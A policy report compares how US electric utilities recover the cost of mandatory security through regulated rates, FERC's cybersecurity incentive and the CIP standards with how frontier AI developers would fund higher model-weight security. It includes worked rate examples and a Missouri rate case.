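# Who pays for mandatory security: regulated utilities and frontier AI developers

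## How a regulated utility and an AI developer each pay for security

Governments require some private companies to protect their systems against theft, sabotage and spying. The company's customers, its owners, taxpayers or a government agency that buys its products can pay for this protection. In the United States, most electric utilities can ask a public regulator to approve higher prices that cover the expense, a procedure known as cost recovery. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such regulator. They have to cover the expense through the prices they set, their profit margins or their investors' capital.

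Mandatory cybersecurity standards already cover much of the American electricity grid, and some security researchers want frontier AI developers to reach a much higher standard of protection than they had in the mid-2020s. Anyone who cites the grid as a precedent for making that higher standard mandatory can expect the objection that utilities recover their security costs and AI developers would not, which is plausible but leaves out much of how utilities are paid.

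### Why utilities have regulated prices

A second set of power lines down the same street would roughly double the cost of the wires without bringing anyone more electricity. This makes electricity distribution a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. John Stuart Mill described the problem in 1848 with London's gas and water in mind. Around 1900, competing firms strung duplicate networks over lower Manhattan. The weaker ones soon went bankrupt or sold out to a single company, which became Consolidated Edison, according to Jim Lazar's *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2016).

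Customers of a monopoly utility cannot go elsewhere, so it could charge more than its costs justify. State governments therefore have public utility commissions set electricity prices. These commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, private companies that raise money from shareholders and bondholders and sell power to about three-quarters of Americans. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the pricing of most long-distance transmission. A utility must serve anyone who asks and can pay the approved price. The state commission adds up the cost of service and sets prices that should cover it plus a reasonable profit. Customers who pay these prices are called ratepayers.

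### From a security purchase to a customer's bill

The commission's first task is to work out the revenue requirement, the total that a utility may collect in a year. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual for commissioners from the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, gives a formula that amounts to this:

> Revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

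Operating expenses are recurring costs such as wages, fuel, insurance and outside contractors, and customers repay them dollar for dollar. Customers repay the purchase price of long-lived equipment over the equipment's life, and each year's share is called depreciation. The part they have not yet repaid is part of the rate base, the undepreciated investment on which the utility may earn a return. That return has to pay the investors and lenders who supplied the capital. Lazar's illustrative utility raises 45 percent of its capital from ordinary shareholders at 10 percent and 45 percent from long-term lenders at 7 percent. The rest comes from preferred shares and short-term loans, and the blended return is 8.3 percent.

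Suppose a utility with a million customers buys $10 million of security equipment that lasts ten years and costs $2 million a year to run, and the commission allows an 8 percent return. Ignoring taxes, charges rise by $3.8 million in the first year, or $3.80 per customer. That covers $2 million for running costs, $1 million for depreciation, and $800,000 for the return on the $10 million customers have yet to repay. The increase then shrinks as customers pay off the investment.

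| Year | Investment still unpaid at start of year | Running costs | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Total charge | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $2m | $1m | $0.80m | $3.80m | $3.80 |
| 2 | $9m | $2m | $1m | $0.72m | $3.72m | $3.72 |
| 5 | $6m | $2m | $1m | $0.48m | $3.48m | $3.48 |
| 10 | $1m | $2m | $1m | $0.08m | $3.08m | $3.08 |
| All ten years | | $20m | $10m | $4.40m | $34.40m | $34.40 |

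Over the ten years, each customer pays $34.40 for equipment and upkeep that cost the utility $30. The other $4.40 compensates investors for waiting to be repaid.

Real bills would differ a little from $3.80. A utility owes income tax on the return it pays shareholders, but not on the interest it pays lenders. With Lazar's mix of capital and a federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that tax would add about 13 cents to each customer's first-year charge. Commissions also divide the total unevenly among households, shops and factories.

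The formula treats the two kinds of spending differently, which may affect how utility managers view a security mandate. The company only recovers the $2 million of running costs, but it earns a return on the $10 million of equipment for a decade. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that a company under this kind of regulation will spend too much on capital if its allowed return exceeds what its investors require. On that view, a utility can profit from a rule that makes it buy hardware. If the allowed return only matches what investors require, the company gains nothing from owning more equipment. It is hard to know which case applies because, as Lazar observes, nobody can measure the cost of shareholders' capital precisely, and the parties to a rate case fight over it more than over almost anything else. FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment*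 (2023) established a separate federal reward for voluntary investments in grid cybersecurity.

### The limits of recovery

Lazar writes that no binding agreement protects the owners of a utility in the United States. People in the industry sometimes describe regulation as a compact in which the utility accepts a duty to serve and the state promises to let it recover its costs, but he says the Supreme Court has never accepted this idea in a line of cases from 1877 to 1989. Regulated utilities have gone bankrupt because the revenue their commissions allowed did not cover what their managers had committed them to pay. NARUC's version of the formula labels the return "authorized (not guaranteed)".

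Prudence review is the most direct threat to recovering the cost of a particular security purchase. The commission asks whether the cost was reasonable when the utility incurred it, and its staff, the state's consumer advocate and large industrial customers can all challenge the utility's case. The equipment must also be "used and useful", meaning that it is in service and that the utility's service would be worse or more expensive without it. The utility has the burden of proof, although commissions often presume prudence until someone produces evidence against it. If the commission in the example decided that a careful buyer would have paid $7 million for the equipment, it would add only $7 million to the rate base. First-year charges would be $3.26 million, and shareholders would permanently lose the $3 million that the commission excluded.

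Security spending is hard to assess in such a review because its effectiveness is hard to judge. A commission can compare the price of a transformer with what a neighboring utility paid. It has much less evidence of whether a monitoring system has made a break-in less likely, and the evidence that would help is often something the utility wants to keep from attackers. Commissions can partly solve this problem by ordering confidential handling. *Evaluating the Prudency of Cybersecurity Investments* (Ragazzi, Stefanini and Benintendi, 2020), written under an American aid program for Europe and Eurasia, gives energy regulators guidelines on the question. The energy association USEA called the guidelines the first of their kind and described the regulator's duty as making sure that the spending is "reasonable, prudent, and effective".

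A mandate probably makes it easier for a utility to justify its security spending. If the law requires a company to install monitoring equipment, nobody can argue that a prudent manager would have bought none, only that the company overpaid. A utility that goes beyond the law has to defend the decision to buy as well as the price. So some utilities may have reason to prefer a rule to a recommendation, apart from any return they earn on the equipment.

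Delays in changing rates also cost money. Prices stay the same until the commission changes them, and hearings in a contested case take 6 to 12 months. In Lazar's illustrative timetable, a utility files in spring 2016 based on its 2015 costs and gets its new rates in spring 2017. Suppose the $10 million of equipment goes into service a full year before new rates begin. The old rates don't include its cost, so unless sales grow or other costs fall, shareholders bear the first year's $3.8 million, about 11 percent of the ten-year total, and customers start paying at the second-year figure.

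This regulatory lag can also favor the company. If the commission sets rates on the first year's cost and nobody opens another case until the end of year five, the utility still collects $3.8 million a year while its true cost falls to $3.48 million. It keeps the difference, which totals $800,000 over the period. Commissions generally have the power to order a rate cut, but Lazar calls it unusual for them to use it.

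Regulators have several ways to shorten the wait:

- A formula rate recalculates prices every year from the utility's costs, without a new rate case.
- A rider is a surcharge for one type of cost. An annual correction, the true-up, brings it into line with what the utility actually and prudently spent.
- A regulatory asset is an expense that the commission lets the utility record as if it were an investment and collect over several years.

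These devices make cost recovery much more certain, but NARUC acknowledges that a utility that knows it will recover a particular cost has less reason to keep that cost down.

Many rate cases settle without a ruling on any individual item. In what Lazar calls a "black box" settlement, the parties agree on a total without disclosing the trade-offs behind it. If a utility asks for $60 million, including $3.8 million for security, and accepts $45 million, neither the company nor its critics can show whether customers are paying for the security. Such settlements make it harder to check the claim that utilities recover their security costs in full, even with a public record of every case.

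### A company with competitors

A company in a competitive market can raise its prices without a hearing or prudence review, but its customers can leave. According to Lazar, most businesses charge what the market will bear, and a new expense does not by itself raise that limit. The share of a cost increase that a company recovers through higher prices is called its pass-through.

How much of a security cost a company can pass on to its customers depends on its rivals. For example, a hypothetical company sells a $100 annual subscription to a million customers and spends $40 a year serving each one. A new security rule adds $3.80 per customer, or $3.8 million in total. If the company keeps its price at $100, its owners lose $3.8 million. If it raises the price to $103.80, it restores its $60 margin on each customer who stays but loses that margin on each one who leaves. If the rule does not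 apply to its rivals and 6 percent of its customers switch to them, the company loses $3.6 million in margin. It has then recovered $200,000 of the cost, a pass-through of about 5 percent.

If the rule applies to every seller, all of them face the extra $3.80 and have the same reason to raise prices, so a customer who shops around finds the increase everywhere. The only people who leave are those who would rather do without the service. If they make up 1 percent of customers, the company loses $600,000 of margin and recovers $3.2 million, or 84 percent of the cost. A cost that falls on every rival is therefore easier to pass on than a cost that falls on one. A foreign seller outside the law, or a free substitute, however, moves the company back toward the 5 percent case.

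Who pays also depends on whether the cost grows with sales. In the example, each extra customer added $3.80 of expense, but much security spending is fixed. A guarded building or a team of analysts costs about the same with one million customers as with two. Before the rule, raising the price to $103.80 and losing 6 percent of customers would have cut the company's margin from $60 million to $59.97 million. If the whole $3.8 million is a fixed bill, the company owes it whether or not it raises the price, so raising the price alone would still reduce its profit. The same is true of every rival with the same bill. The owners therefore pay at first. Customers pay later if weaker firms drop out or the survivors hold back investment until prices have risen enough to cover everyone's costs.

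A utility commission treats security guards and analysts as operating expenses and buildings as rate base, and lets the utility recover all of it from ratepayers at the next rate case. Utilities and AI developers differ most in their ability to pass on fixed costs. The difference can be small for costs that rise with sales and affect a whole industry equally, and a competitive firm may even recover those costs sooner than a utility that has to wait for a hearing.

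### Model weights and the five security levels

Model weights are among the things a frontier AI developer has most reason to guard. They are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would therefore get the trained model for little more than the cost of running it, and could use it without the developer's monitoring. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, that the thief could also strip out the safety training.

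RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes physical, insider and supply-chain security in SL5 along with cybersecurity. Companies do not publish their levels, but in May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She described the step to SL5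 as a massive infrastructure effort. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines a parallel set of levels for the techniques behind the models, which can leak in a short conversation.

Much of this protection would benefit people who never buy anything from the developer. Ratepayers who fund a grid's defenses lose power when an attacker damages it, but a developer's customers may notice nothing when a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, because the service keeps working. RAND similarly distinguishes the commercial motive for securing models from the interests of the broader public. A business might pay extra for an AI service that keeps its own data safe, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a rival state from stealing the model. A developer that reaches SL5 alone could not count on selling the added security as a feature.

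### Is it the funding?

Several features of utilities, not only their ability to bill customers for the cost, may explain why they work under mandatory security standards. They have few competitors to lose customers to, and they cannot move their wires abroad. Some may profit from the hardware that a rule requires them to buy. Commissions have also regulated their prices, budgets and construction plans for a century, so new requirements change less for them than they would for a young software company.

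The possible reasons utilities accept security mandates point to different policies for frontier AI developers. If cost recovery is what makes a mandate tolerable, a law for AI developers needs a substitute for it, such as public money, a government customer or a regulated charge. If the absence of competitors matters more, a rule that binds every developer at once might be largely sufficient without a subsidy. If long habit is the reason, neither measure would help much in the first few years. Power plants that sell at market prices offer a useful test, because they operate on the same grid but cannot recover security costs through a regulated rate. If they accept the standards about as readily as utilities do, cost recovery cannot be the only reason utilities accept them.

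## The federal rate incentive for grid cybersecurity

Under a federal infrastructure spending law, electric utilities can earn a reward for some of their security spending, on top of recovering what they spent. Electricity customers, not the Treasury, pay for the reward through rates that FERC regulates. It covers only measures that no law requires, and it ends for any measure that later becomes mandatory. By late September 2024, no utility had applied for it.

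### The instruction from Congress

In December 2020, federal regulators proposed two ways for a utility to earn a rate incentive for cybersecurity. It could apply the mandatory grid standards to facilities that those standards did not cover, or adopt stronger controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework.

Congress then added section 219A to the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It did so through section 40123 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021. Congress directed FERC to reward utilities for investing in advanced cybersecurity technology and for joining programs that share information about threats. It defined the technology broadly, as anything that improves a utility's ability to protect against, detect, respond to or recover from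 a cyber threat. It also required the resulting rates to be "just and reasonable", the usual legal standard for federal electricity prices. Much of the later argument came from these two requirements, because a reward large enough to change what a utility does will also be large enough for its customers to notice.

In September 2022, FERC dropped its 2020 proposal and issued a new one under the new law (FERC, 2022). It issued the final rule, Order No. 893, in April 2023, and the rule took effect that July.

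### Which utilities and which spending

Any utility with a cost-based rate on file at FERC may apply, including public power agencies and cooperatives. FERC estimated that 1,669 utilities are eligible. Power plants that sell at market prices are excluded unless they give up market pricing altogether. Gas and oil pipeline groups asked for the same incentive, but FERC replied that section 219A covers only electricity.

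The spending has to pass two tests. First, it must materially improve the utility's cybersecurity. FERC judges this using sources such as NIST's catalog of security controls and specific recommendations from the FBI or the National Security Agency. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, objected that Congress had never used the word "materially" and that the test would produce inconsistent results. FERC answered that without such a test, any voluntary security purchase would qualify for the incentive, even if it did not make the utility safer.

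A utility does not have to show that the benefits of its cybersecurity spending exceed the costs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, an advocate for the state's utility customers, wanted proof of measurable savings, and FERC called that impractical for cybersecurity. FERC also refused to check afterwards whether each measure had worked, since nobody can count the attacks that a defense deterred. Utilities must report their purchases every year, but these reports give regulators little evidence of whether the spending helped.

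The second test is that the spending is voluntary. Spending fails if a reliability standard, a law, a merger condition or a legal settlement already requires it, and a senior official of the utility must attest that none of these does. A duty disqualifies a purchase only if it requires a specific outcome or action, so a vague duty to improve security does not disqualify it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory grid standards, warned that it would be hard to separate spending on compliance from spending beyond it. Its standards set outcomes and let utilities choose the tools, so a utility may be using a product that no rule mentions in order to comply. FERC decided that only spending beyond what compliance required would qualify. A utility that pays $3 million a year for a monitoring service when a $2 million version would satisfy the standard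 could claim the incentive on $1 million, if it could separate the two amounts in its accounts.

The spending must also be new. A utility cannot claim the incentive for anything it had already been doing for more than three months when it applied, except threat-sharing programs.

### Three ways to qualify

FERC keeps a prequalified list of spending that it presumes to be a material improvement. An opponent can still argue that a listed item would do little for a particular utility. The list started with two items:

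- The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) is a Department of Energy program through which utilities and the government exchange threat information, some of it classified.
- Internal network security monitoring means watching the traffic inside a utility's own network for intruders who have already got past its outer defenses.

The incentive could do little to change utilities' behavior on either item. State regulators from Maryland and Pennsylvania told FERC that most major investor-owned utilities already took part in CRISP. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, said that an incentive could not induce a company to do what it had already done. FERC let existing members claim the incentive for their future costs anyway, because Congress had told it to encourage participation. Before FERC finished the incentive rule, it had also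 ordered NERC to write a mandatory internal monitoring standard for the more important grid systems. Once such a standard takes effect, the incentive ends for the systems it covers.

Commenters suggested many additions to the list, including private wireless networks, tools for assessing suppliers and software that analyzes user behavior. FERC added none of them, in most cases because it found the suggestion too vague or saw too little evidence that the measure would help every utility.

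A utility can also ask for a case-by-case review of spending that is not on the list. It has to describe its existing defenses, explain how the purchase would strengthen them and tie the purchase to a published federal alert or advisory. FERC gave the example of backing up data on both office and control networks, which the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recommended. Michigan's utility commission opposed this route. It argued that if a measure materially improves security, regulators should consider putting it into the mandatory standards.

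The last route covers early compliance with a standard that FERC has approved but that is not yet in force. A utility that complies two years ahead of the deadline could collect the reward for those two years. The Maryland and Pennsylvania commissions feared that this would encourage delay, because utilities could earn more while a standard was pending. FERC conceded that drafters might lengthen a standard's timetable for this reason, and said it would consider whether the timetable was reasonable before approving the standard.

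### When a measure becomes mandatory

The incentive comes closest to paying for a mandate when a utility complies early, but it ends on the day the mandate takes effect. For example, a utility spends $5 million on an eligible service and collects it from customers over five years, with an 8 percent return on the uncollected balance. After two years it has collected $2 million of the cost and $720,000 in returns. If a standard then makes the service mandatory, the remaining $3 million leaves the rate base at once and becomes an ordinary expense of that year. The utility loses the $480,000 in returns it would have earned over the last three years.

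The Edison Electric Institute argued that ending the incentive when an investment becomes mandatory would discourage utilities from adopting promising measures early. FERC kept the automatic cutoff, which was still in its public guidance in June 2026.

A utility can still ask to recover all prudent security spending through its ordinary rates, whether or not a rule requires the spending, and those rates pay for mandatory security. In joint comments, the California Public Utilities Commission and the state's water project told FERC that this recovery already gave utilities enough financial reason to buy internal monitoring. They thought a mandatory standard would spread the technology better than a bonus.

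If lawmakers copied Order No. 893 for frontier AI developers, they would reward companies that exceeded the legal minimum but would not change who pays to meet it.

### From a higher return to a later bill

In 2022, FERC proposed a more generous reward than it adopted in the final rule. A utility could have earned an extra 200 basis points, or two percentage points, on the shareholders' money in a qualifying investment for up to five years. Its total return could not have exceeded the top of the range that FERC considers reasonable for that utility.

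In the earlier example of $10 million of security equipment, the bonus would add $90,000 in the first year if shareholders supplied 45 percent of the capital and the whole cost fell under federal rates. The bonus would shrink as customers paid off the equipment. Over five years it would total $360,000 before tax, or 36 cents for each of the million customers.

FERC acknowledged that this bonus was larger than those it usually gave for transmission lines. It reasoned that security purchases cost much less than a transmission project, so an ordinary bonus would produce too little money to affect a utility's decisions. The Edison Electric Institute agreed.

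Consumer advocates, public power agencies and several state regulators opposed the bonus. Some disputed that the sums were small. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which spoke for transmission customers, noted that Duke Energy had put more than $137 million of capital into its cybersecurity program. It added that Virginia had let Dominion Energy spend $910.3 million over ten years on cyber and physical security and telecommunications. Iowa's regulator warned of a perverse incentive to buy unneeded technology. Michigan's regulator said the financial risk of a cyberattack was already a much stronger motive than a bonus of two percentage points on a modest investment.

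FERC sided with the opponents and dropped the bonus. It kept only the second reward it had proposed, which lets a utility defer expenses. The utility records a running cost, such as a monitoring subscription, as a regulatory asset and collects it over up to five years, earning a return on the uncollected part. It can defer each year's expenses this way for the first five years after approval, and expenses for a threat-sharing program for as long as it takes part.

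The deferral fit the way utilities now buy security. Software that a company once bought and treated as an investment is now often a subscription, which counts as an expense, as do consultants, training and cloud services. The deferral lets a utility earn a return on all of these, which would weaken any preference for equipment, as described by Averch and Johnson. The final rule offers no extra return on equipment, and usually none on software that a utility buys outright.

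Commissioner James Danly dissented and called the rule "a tepid response to a clear Congressional mandate". He quoted Willie Phillips, by then FERC's chairman, who had written in support of the 2022 proposal that offering less than its 200 basis points and five years would probably not move utilities to act. Danly also objected that Congress had ordered FERC to establish rewards based on performance, while the majority had only considered them. He suggested tying a utility's rate to the number and severity of its cybersecurity incidents.

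No commenter had explicitly supported performance-based rates. The Edison Electric Institute said the industry had no clear measure of cybersecurity performance, and Iowa's regulator said the cause of a failure is often hard to trace. Danly's version has another weakness, because a utility with poor monitoring would detect and report fewer intrusions. Events after 2023, however, fit his prediction about the bonus better than the majority's.

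### What the deferral is worth

The $5 million expense shows why a utility might not care about the deferral. The table assumes that the utility pays the whole bill at the start and collects from customers at the end of each year. The last column gives each payment's value on the day the utility spent the money, discounted at 8 percent a year.

| Year | Unpaid at start of year | Cost collected | Return at 8% | Customers pay | Value at the start |
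|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5m | $1m | $0.40m | $1.40m | $1.30m |
| 2 | $4m | $1m | $0.32m | $1.32m | $1.13m |
| 3 | $3m | $1m | $0.24m | $1.24m | $0.98m |
| 4 | $2m | $1m | $0.16m | $1.16m | $0.85m |
| 5 | $1m | $1m | $0.08m | $1.08m | $0.74m |
| Total | | $5m | $1.20m | $6.20m | $5.00m |

Customers pay $1.2 million more than the service cost, which looks like a bonus. But if the utility's investors and lenders also require 8 percent, the payments are worth exactly $5 million at the start, the same as immediate recovery. The utility gains only if its allowed return is higher than its real cost of capital:

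> Gain = (allowed return − cost of capital) × present value of the unpaid balances

If the utility can raise money at 7 percent, the unpaid balances have a present value of $12.9 million, and the utility gains 1 percent of that, or about $129,000. If it has to pay 9 percent, it loses about $123,000. The bonus that FERC rejected would instead have raised the allowed return itself.

In most cases the gain would be smaller, because security systems usually serve the whole company and FERC allows the incentive only on the share of their cost that belongs in federal rates. That share is typically based on the portion of payroll that goes to transmission work. If it is 10 percent, the $129,000 falls to about $12,900. FERC estimated the paperwork at $7,280 for the application and $3,640 for each annual report, or $25,480 with five reports. Even with a favorable cost of capital, this utility would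 spend more on paperwork than it gained.

The deferral could benefit a utility more if its federal rate stays fixed between rate cases. Congress let utilities apply for the incentive without reopening their other costs, so such a utility might begin collecting a new expense that it would otherwise have absorbed until its next case. Utilities with formula rates have less to gain.

The parties also disagreed about how deferral affects customers. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel objected that they would pay more in total than if the utility collected the expense in one year. FERC replied that customers benefit from paying later. Both are right, and whether customers come out ahead depends on what they could do with the money in the meantime. If they earn 4 percent on savings, the five payments are equivalent to paying $5.55 million today, so deferral makes the service about 11 percent more expensive.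 If they carry credit card debt at 20 percent, the payments are equivalent to $3.79 million today, so deferral makes the service much cheaper.

### No applicants by September 2024

FERC assumed in its paperwork estimate that 50 utilities a year would apply. Almost fifteen months after the rule took effect, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024) that no utility had started the process.

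The firm's first explanation was that the reward is too small. Most eligible projects probably cost a few million dollars, and five years of returns on that sum is not much money. The calculation above makes this more persuasive, because most or all of that return goes to investors. The ITC Companies, a group of transmission owners, had warned FERC during the rulemaking that even the 200-point bonus would often not be worth the administrative cost.

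Morgan Lewis also blamed the legal process, because a customer group can protest an application. If the dispute goes to a hearing, legal fees could easily exceed the reward. Applicants might ask for a smaller reward to avoid a dispute, which would make applying even less worthwhile. FERC's estimate of 80 hours per application covers only uncontested filings.

The other two explanations are weaker. One is that the prequalified list was too short, but a utility without internal monitoring could have used the list as it stood, and a utility with another project could have asked for a case-by-case review. The other is that power plants that sell at market prices were excluded. That may explain why those plants did not apply, but most transmission providers have cost-based rates, and they did not apply either.

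The clearest evidence about the size of the reward is that none of the utilities already in CRISP applied. Their program was on the list, the three-month limit did not apply to them, and they could have deferred their costs for as long as they remained members by changing only their accounting. Confidentiality may have deterred some utilities, since an applicant has to describe its existing defenses, although it can ask FERC to keep the sensitive parts secret.

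Morgan Lewis concluded that the incentives were too low to encourage the investments Congress wanted. The absence of applications shows that utilities did not want this reward, but they may still have spent enough on security. A utility that already expects to recover its costs through ordinary rates can buy the same equipment and services without applying.

FERC does not appear to have changed or withdrawn the incentive. Its guidance still explained how to apply in June 2026, and as of August 6, 2026, *Cybersecurity Investment Provisions* (2023), section 35.48 of title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, listed no amendments after June 2023. Neither document gives the number of utilities that have applied, so the count of zero covers only the period up to September 2024.

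## Mandatory grid security standards and the customers who pay for them

Utilities recover the cost of legally required security measures through ordinary electricity rates, not through the federal incentive. These measures come from the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, federal rules for protecting the computers, buildings and staff that run the high-voltage grid. FERC usually lets utilities pass compliance costs on to customers quickly. State commissions can take longer and sometimes refuse part of the cost.

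### From voluntary rules to section 215

For about thirty years the electricity industry operated under voluntary reliability rules that NERC wrote. On August 14, 2003, a blackout struck parts of the Northeast, the Midwest and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. A joint American and Canadian task force found that several companies had broken NERC's rules and that these violations had directly contributed to the blackout. It also found the rules so vague that a company could run an unreliable system and still claim to be following them. In its *Policy Statement on Matters Related to Bulk Power System Reliability* (2004), FERC called for a law to make the rules clear and enforceable.

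Congress provided for mandatory grid security standards in 2005, when it added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system to comply with the approved standards. The bulk-power system is the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it reliable, so the law does not cover the wires on a residential street. The requirement applies to public power agencies, cooperatives, shareholder-owned utilities and power plants that have no regulated rate. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt.

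FERC certified NERC, an independent nonprofit, to write the standards, which FERC cannot write itself. Companies on NERC's register comment and vote on each draft. NERC then files the standard with FERC, which approves it if it is reasonable, does not unduly favor anyone and serves the public interest. FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject.

NERC enforces the standards with the help of regional bodies. Before penalizing a company, NERC must give it notice and offer a hearing. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty can take effect on the 31st day after filing unless FERC steps in. FERC can also impose penalties on its own. A penalty must be reasonably proportionate to the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

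FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008, and there are now fourteen. They sort the grid's computer systems by the harm an attacker could do with them. Large control centers rank as high impact, while smaller control centers and large substations and power plants rank as medium. Everything else is low impact, and most of the requirements do not apply to it. The standards cover matters such as staff background checks, network perimeters, software patches, suppliers and recovery plans. FERC (2026) describes them as results-based, leaving each company to choose its technology.

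### FERC's promise to approve security costs

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and well before security standards became mandatory, FERC issued *Extraordinary Expenditures Necessary to Safeguard National Energy Supplies* (2001). FERC assured electric, gas and oil companies that it would approve applications to recover the prudent cost of protecting their systems, and invited them to propose a surcharge on top of their existing rates.

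The surcharge mattered most to companies with frozen rates, or with indexed rates that rise by a set formula regardless of the company's costs. Without it, such a company might have had no way to recover an unexpected expense for years. FERC (2002) later wrote that it had also promised to give these filings its highest priority. A FERC spokeswoman told the Oil & Gas Journal that a gas rate filing normally took 30 days and an electric transmission filing 60, and that the commission had not acted in response to requests. FERC did not say which security measures would qualify.

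A week after the attacks, FERC's chairman made a broader version of the argument to Congress, testifying that investors were not eager to put money into energy infrastructure without "clear rules and assurance of cost recovery" (Wood 2001, *National Electricity Policy*).

In 2004, FERC extended the policy to the cost of complying with NERC's rules, but warned that it might deny full recovery to a transmission company that failed to provide reliable service. In the 2005 law, Congress directed FERC to allow recovery of all prudent costs of complying with the mandatory standards. Transmission owners therefore had this assurance before the first CIP standards took effect. It covers only the rates that FERC sets, and state commissions that set retail prices have to judge the costs for themselves.

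### The transmission route

Many transmission owners charge formula rates that FERC has approved. If an owner expects to spend $3.8 million next year on CIP compliance for its transmission control center, it includes that figure in its projected costs and begins collecting in January. If the work costs $4.3 million, the annual true-up adds the other $500,000 to a later year's rates, usually with interest. The owner recovers the full amount unless a customer persuades FERC that the spending was imprudent, and that customer would first have to find the expense among all the others in the owner's accounts.

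The customers who pay this rate are mostly other utilities and the owner's retail business, which then have to recover the cost from households and firms. In Kansas, transmission costs appear on the monthly bill as a surcharge separate from base rates, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. A security cost in that surcharge can reach a household without a full rate case. Neighboring Missouri was much less willing to let utilities recover costs this way.

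### Kansas City Power & Light asks for a tracker

In October 2014, Kansas City Power & Light (KCP&L) asked Missouri's commission for higher rates while preparing for version 5 of the CIP standards, a major revision due to take effect in April 2016. KCP&L planned about twenty projects to meet the new standards and did not yet know what they would cost.

KCP&L therefore asked for a tracker, an account that records the difference between what a utility spends on something and what its rates allow for it. The commission deals with the balance in the next rate case. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Randy S. Gross*, Gross (2015) testified for the commission's staff that KCP&L wanted to recover all of its CIP and cybersecurity costs this way, with no cap. He knew of no other regulated utility in Missouri that had such a tracker or had asked for one.

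In *In the Matter of Kansas City Power & Light*, decided in September 2015, the Missouri Public Service Commission let the company (KCP&L) charge customers for its existing level of security spending but kept the amount confidential. The commission refused the tracker because KCP&L had not shown that the expected increase was extraordinary. It found that complying with the standards would be an ongoing cost for the foreseeable future, which counted against special treatment.

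It also objected that trackers match costs and revenues from different periods. A tracker follows one rising expense and leaves out other changes since the last rate case, such as higher sales or a smaller payroll. Customers could pay extra for security in a year when the company's total costs had fallen.

As a fallback, KCP&L asked the commission to add $3.5 million a year to its rates for expected increases in security costs. It would credit customers with any unspent amount plus interest, and its shareholders would cover any spending above that amount. The commission refused this too, because the company had first raised it late in the case and had not adequately explained the estimate. KCP&L replied that it had been submitting detailed forecasts since its first testimony.

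Kansas City Power & Light complained in its request for a rehearing that regulatory lag would now hurt its shareholders, because it expected security costs to outgrow the allowance and thought higher sales were unlikely to offset them.

The allowance came from actual spending in the twelve months to May 31, 2015, ten months before the new standards were due. KCP&L had expected the last of its project teams to start work only at the end of April, so that period can have included little of the work. The commission found that security costs would rise mainly in 2015 and then decline for two years. KCP&L said its running costs would keep rising and that the other parties' figures included equipment purchases. Both may have been right, with spending on equipment falling while the cost of staff and services rose.

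On appeal, the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the commission and left the treatment of regulatory lag to the commission's expertise (*In the Matter of Kansas City Power & Light Company's Request*, 2016). Three days after the decision, KCP&L withdrew a similar proposal it had made in its next rate case (*Kansas City Power & Light Company's Notice of Withdrawal of its Proposal*, 2016, in the commission's docket).

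KCP&L had asked for $120.9 million and received $89.7 million, The Missouri Times reported in *PSC determines rate increase for Kansas City Power & Light*. The disputed $3.5 million equaled about 4 percent of what it received. The company recovered the cost of security it had already bought, but its shareholders bore the risk of an upcoming federal requirement.

Missouri also kept some federally approved charges from going straight onto customers' bills. Kansas City Power & Light (KCP&L) pays its regional grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool, FERC-approved rates to use the region's transmission lines. The state commission allowed only about 7 percent of those charges into the adjustment that updates bills between rate cases. KCP&L calculated that its owners would absorb 93 percent of any increase between rate cases, or keep 93 percent of any saving. It argued that a state must pass on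 charges that a federal regulator has approved, but the appeals court let the decision stand. The court also rejected that argument from a sister company in a dispute over transmission from an out-of-state power plant, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *KCP&L Greater Missouri Operations Company (KCP&L-GMO)*. A utility can thus pay a federally approved transmission rate, including any security costs it covers, and still have trouble recovering the money from its own customers.

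### What compliance costs

Nobody publishes the full cost of the CIP standards. The closest thing to a national figure is FERC's estimate of the paperwork, which a federal law on record-keeping requires it to produce. FERC (2026) estimated that 1,492 American organizations together spend 833,369 hours a year on this paperwork, which costs $64.4 million at $77.30 per hour of staff time.

| Standard | Subject | Hours a year | Cost a year |
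|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 | Security management | 384,635 | $29.7m |
| CIP-002 and CIP-004 to CIP-011 | Ranking systems, staff, networks, buildings, incidents, recovery and records | 240,000 | $18.6m |
| CIP-015 | Detecting intruders inside a network | 136,000 | $10.5m |
| CIP-012 | Communications between control centers | 60,092 | $4.6m |
| CIP-013 | Suppliers | 12,000 | $0.9m |
| CIP-014 | Physical attacks on key substations | 642 | $0.05m |
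| Total | | 833,369 | $64.4m |

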